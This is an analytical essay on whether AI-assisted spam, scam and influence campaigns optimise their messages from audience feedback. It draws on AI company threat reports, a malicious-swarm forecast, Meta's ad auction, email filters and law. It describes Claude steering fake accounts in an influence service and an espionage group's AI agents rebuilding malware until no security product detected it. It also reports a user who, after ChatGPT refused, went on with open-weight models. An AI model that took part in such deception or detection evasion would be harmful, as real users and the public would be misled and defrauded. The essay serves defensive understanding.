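The most automated campaign in Anthropic's 2026 account collected no audience response, as far as the company describes. One person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Another program queued the finished videos on YouTube a month or more ahead, so viewers' reactions to one video could hardly affect the next.

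A Turkish company's election-manipulation platform, aimed at Malaysia, counted likes and views for its roughly 1,000 fake accounts, but it also generated artificial likes and views. Operators could set how many artificial views each politician should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million. A system that optimised messages using those totals would be learning partly from its own bots.

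View counts can mislead even when the views are real. In an operation linked to the Russian network Rybar, a user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. One was posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers and got more than 150,000 views, while another was posted by an account with 827 followers and got 57. The first got over 2,600 times as many views, but less than four times as many per follower. Software that compared raw views would have attributed the difference to the wording, when it came mostly from the account.

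OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who posed as Americans to criticise data centres. One of their internal work reports recommended that staff repeatedly test topics, formats and audiences, and combine this with Facebook ads. OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts.

Earlier cases fit the same pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service in which Claude decided when more than 100 fake accounts should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. Claude based its decisions on each account's assigned politics and the client's aims, not on which earlier comments had worked. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) included comment spam, apparently from the Philippines,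 in June, and Anthropic (2025) listed a romance scam bot among its cases in August. In October, OpenAI was still finding that offenders added AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it.

| Campaign | Response measured | How later messages changed |
|---|---|---|
| AkiraBot | Delivery only | A programmer released new versions |
| "Date Bait" scam | Tracked links and payments | Staff and chatbots dealt with each victim |
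| Dating apps | Replies and signs of suspicion | Personas adapted within each conversation |
| Bangladeshi fake news | None described | Software produced fixed batches |
| Malaysian election platform | Likes and views, many of them fake | No updating described |
| Data-centre campaign | Tests planned | No automatic updating described |

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2025 also quotes click rates for AI phishing, but they match the rates in Heiding and colleagues' small experiment, so they should not count as independent evidence from real campaigns.

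### A closed loop with software as the audience

One group did run a closed loop, but used it to improve its malware rather than its messages. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware. When one did, the agents rebuilt the malware and checked again, until no product detected it.

The same group automated much of its phishing. Its agents sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins, but a person used the results to refine the agents' instructions when needed. For malware, the group automated this step too, so the results from one version changed the next without a person's involvement.

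The quality of the feedback probably explains the difference. Attackers can test against a security product as often as they like and get a clear result within moments, whereas people respond slowly and rarely. Graham-Cumming's 2004 spam experiment had the same advantage because it tested messages against a filter. Real attackers now have the skills to build such feedback loops, so the messaging cases probably lacked a good response signal, or enough reason to collect one.

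### What the companies could miss

AI companies see the requests people send to their models, but little of what happens afterwards. Anthropic says its visibility into an influence operation ends once the operation is live, and it relies on public sources from then on.

A spammer could easily do the updating out of the AI company's sight. A bandit algorithm is a few lines of ordinary code and doesn't need a language model, so the spammer could run it on their own computer and ask the company's model only for ten more subject lines in the style of three examples, as an honest marketer would. The dating apps were also hard to identify from a single conversation, because their instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play and neither the payments nor the deception was visible.

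The companies also can't see models that people run on their own computers. A spammer who makes a modest living from a working optimisation loop may never be investigated.

On the other hand, Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, and a scam that automatically revised its messages based on victims' responses would be an obvious candidate. Offenders also use AI to build their tools, including the Malaysian dashboards, so an AI company might see an optimiser being built. The lack of examples is therefore fair evidence that closed message loops are uncommon among the operations these companies catch, but much weaker evidence about careful senders who use their own hardware.

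### The forecast of self-optimising swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect influence campaigns to become much more adaptive. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories,
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content,
- adapt in real time to engagement and human responses,
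- need little human oversight, and
- can work across several platforms.

Most of these properties have already appeared in real campaigns, though not all together. The 2025 influence service maintained more than 100 consistent personas. A French advertising agency rewrote the same stories with opposite slants for about 70 fake news sites, and the Bangladeshi operation ran across three platforms with little supervision. The evidence is weakest for adaptation. Claude could choose which posts the fake accounts reacted to, but no case shows agents testing different messages and spreading the most successful ones.

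Schroeder and colleagues predict that AI swarms with enough signals "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" and copy the successful versions faster than people could. They present this as a possibility, not something they have observed. They argue that human labour limited earlier campaigns, and that AI removes much of the work of writing, posting and revising. Their example of an earlier campaign is the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content.

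The swarm would still need real readers to test its messages. A million tests, each comparing two versions with 1,000 views per version, would need two billion views and would detect only large differences. Detecting an increase in response rate from 3% to 3.3% in each test would bring the total to more than 100 billion views. Pooling results across similar messages or using a reward model would reduce these numbers, but not to zero.

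Known campaigns get very few audience responses. In one status update, a Chinese operator recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had drawn over 300 shares or comments. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles, and Anthropic saw little sign of a real audience for most of them. If hardly anyone reads the messages, the condition of "sufficient signals" isn't met, and faster testing doesn't help.

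A swarm with a large following or money for advertising would be in a different position. Some of the harms in the forecast also don't require learning. Thousands of fake accounts could use messages that never improve to harass a journalist or create a false impression of public agreement. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues later examined the risks for democracy and development in Africa in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026).

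### Fraud through a platform's own optimiser

Fraudsters who buy ads can use the platform's own delivery system, which learns who responds to which ad, so they don't need to build their own optimisation loop.

Meta's auction shows how this can favour a scam. Simplified, the value of an ad in the auction is

value = bid × predicted chance of the desired response + quality score

Suppose an honest investment firm and a fraudster both bid $10 per sign-up. If the predicted response is 0.5% for the honest ad and 1.5% for the fraudster's promise of impossible returns, the first term, bid times predicted response, is 5 cents for the firm and 15 cents for the fraudster. The quality score may narrow the gap, but the fraudster can also afford a higher bid if each victim loses a lot of money. No one has to intend this result, because the system learns only that the promise attracts people.

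"Date Bait" worked partly in this way. OpenAI judged that the targeted ads were probably a main source of its engagement. For influence campaigns more generally, OpenAI considered the accounts' reach more important than the use of AI to write the posts.

In November 2025, Reuters published an investigation based on Meta's internal documents, *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*. Meta had estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day (those with clear signs of fraud), or roughly four for each of its about 3.5 billion daily users. Reuters also reported that people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because the system treated clicks as a sign of interest.

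According to the same documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that level, it charged suspicious advertisers more. A 95% threshold makes sense if wrongly banning an honest business is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in place, since 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, Meta would ban none of them, and about 90 fraudsters would keep advertising at a higher price.

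Meta replied that the documents gave a "selective view" of its work against fraud. It said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months and it had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. Both figures suggest real effort, but people don't report scams they fail to recognise, and the number of removals doesn't show how many scam ads remain. Meta's review does stop some ads, including eight from the four AI agencies.

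Any fraudster with a payment card can use this route, and it offers far more data than a private mailing list could. It can also be remedied centrally, because Meta can change the threshold, the price penalty or the prediction for every advertiser at once, whereas nobody can do that for thousands of private loops.

### Filters and rules for bulk senders

Filters screen messages before recipients can respond. Generated text makes filters that look for repeated wording less effective, and SentinelLABS suggests that AkiraBot's web addresses were easier to block than its messages. But language models can also filter messages by meaning. Heiding and colleagues tested this on 381 emails, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of the phishing ones.

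If a filter performed that well in practice, only one phishing email in 36 would get through, so the sender would have to send 36,000 emails to test a message on 1,000 people.

The experiment was too small to show whether a mail provider could use such a filter. Providers can block very little legitimate mail before customers complain. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate and the model had passed every one, its true false-alarm rate could still have been almost 0.8%. At that rate, somebody who gets 100 wanted emails a week might lose nearly one a week. The test set was also fixed, so it couldn't show how well the filter would work once attackers responded to it.

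OpenAI estimated in *Scam operations* (2025) that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. The estimate counts uses of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how many people avoided a loss.

Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have also required bulk senders to prove that they control the address they send from, offer an easy way to unsubscribe, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users. It later reported that unauthenticated mail to those users fell by 65% in 2024.

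That is good evidence that senders complied, but not that spam fell by the same amount. Authentication confirms which domain a message came from, and fraudsters can send authenticated messages from domains they own.

The complaint limit is more relevant to a feedback loop because it penalises messages that some people click on but others resent. Suppose the promoter's alarmist subject lines raise opens from 20% to 26% and complaints from 0.1% to 0.4%. Among 100,000 recipients, complaints rise from 100 to 400, over the limit of 300. The provider may then block the newsletter or send it to spam folders, which would lose the promoter far more readers than the new subject lines attracted. A loop whose reward was reduced by complaints would learn to avoid such lines.

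These rules apply only to email. AkiraBot's contact forms and the swarm's social media posts fall outside them.

### Removing accounts

AI companies can stop a campaign from generating more text with their own models. OpenAI disabled the access key that AkiraBot used, and Anthropic says it banned the French agency's account before the network had built a real audience.

Many offenders come back or switch to other models. Anthropic began investigating a Kenyan campaign after OpenAI warned it about someone who had returned following an earlier ban. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the politician who became Japan's prime minister, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. In later reports to ChatGPT, the user mentioned local teams experimenting with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Both are open-weight models, which anyone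 can download and run, so no provider can switch them off.

A spammer doesn't need the best model either. AkiraBot used a small, cheap one, and small open models wrote the automated emails that fooled some employees at TU Braunschweig. A banned spammer also keeps the response data. If the loop stores its lessons as written notes, the spammer can give them to another model. The spammer would lose only the progress made by retraining a model on the provider's computers.

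Social media platforms can remove the accounts that deliver the messages, which may do more damage to a campaign because followers are harder to replace than text. By the Chinese user's own count, platforms took down almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within days. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look continuously for suspicious coordination between accounts instead of judging whether each post is true. Similar coordination had exposed the French agency's sites, which published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

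Real protesters also post at the same time about the same thing, which makes detection difficult. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to learn to imitate them, so the researchers aim to make manipulation more expensive, not impossible. They also doubt platforms will act voluntarily, since fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They suggest mandatory audits, with financial penalties such as exclusion from advertising markets.

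### Law

The American CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows unsolicited commercial email but prohibits deceptive subject lines and requires a way to opt out. European Union law generally requires companies to get consent before sending marketing email to individuals. These rules apply whether a person or a program wrote the message.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed to have it. It could therefore apply to an optimisation loop that starts producing deceptive messages nobody intended, although its owner might argue that the technique was not purposeful. Most clickbait newsletters would probably not cause enough harm to be banned.

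Laws work best against senders whom the authorities can find. About four years after CAN-SPAM took effect, Storm sent billions of pharmacy messages from hijacked computers without their owners' knowledge. Scam centres in Cambodia are similarly hard for a European regulator to reach. Laws have better prospects against commercial influence services. Anthropic traced two of its cases to a registered advertising agency in France and a technology company in Istanbul, which both have names, premises and customers they could lose.
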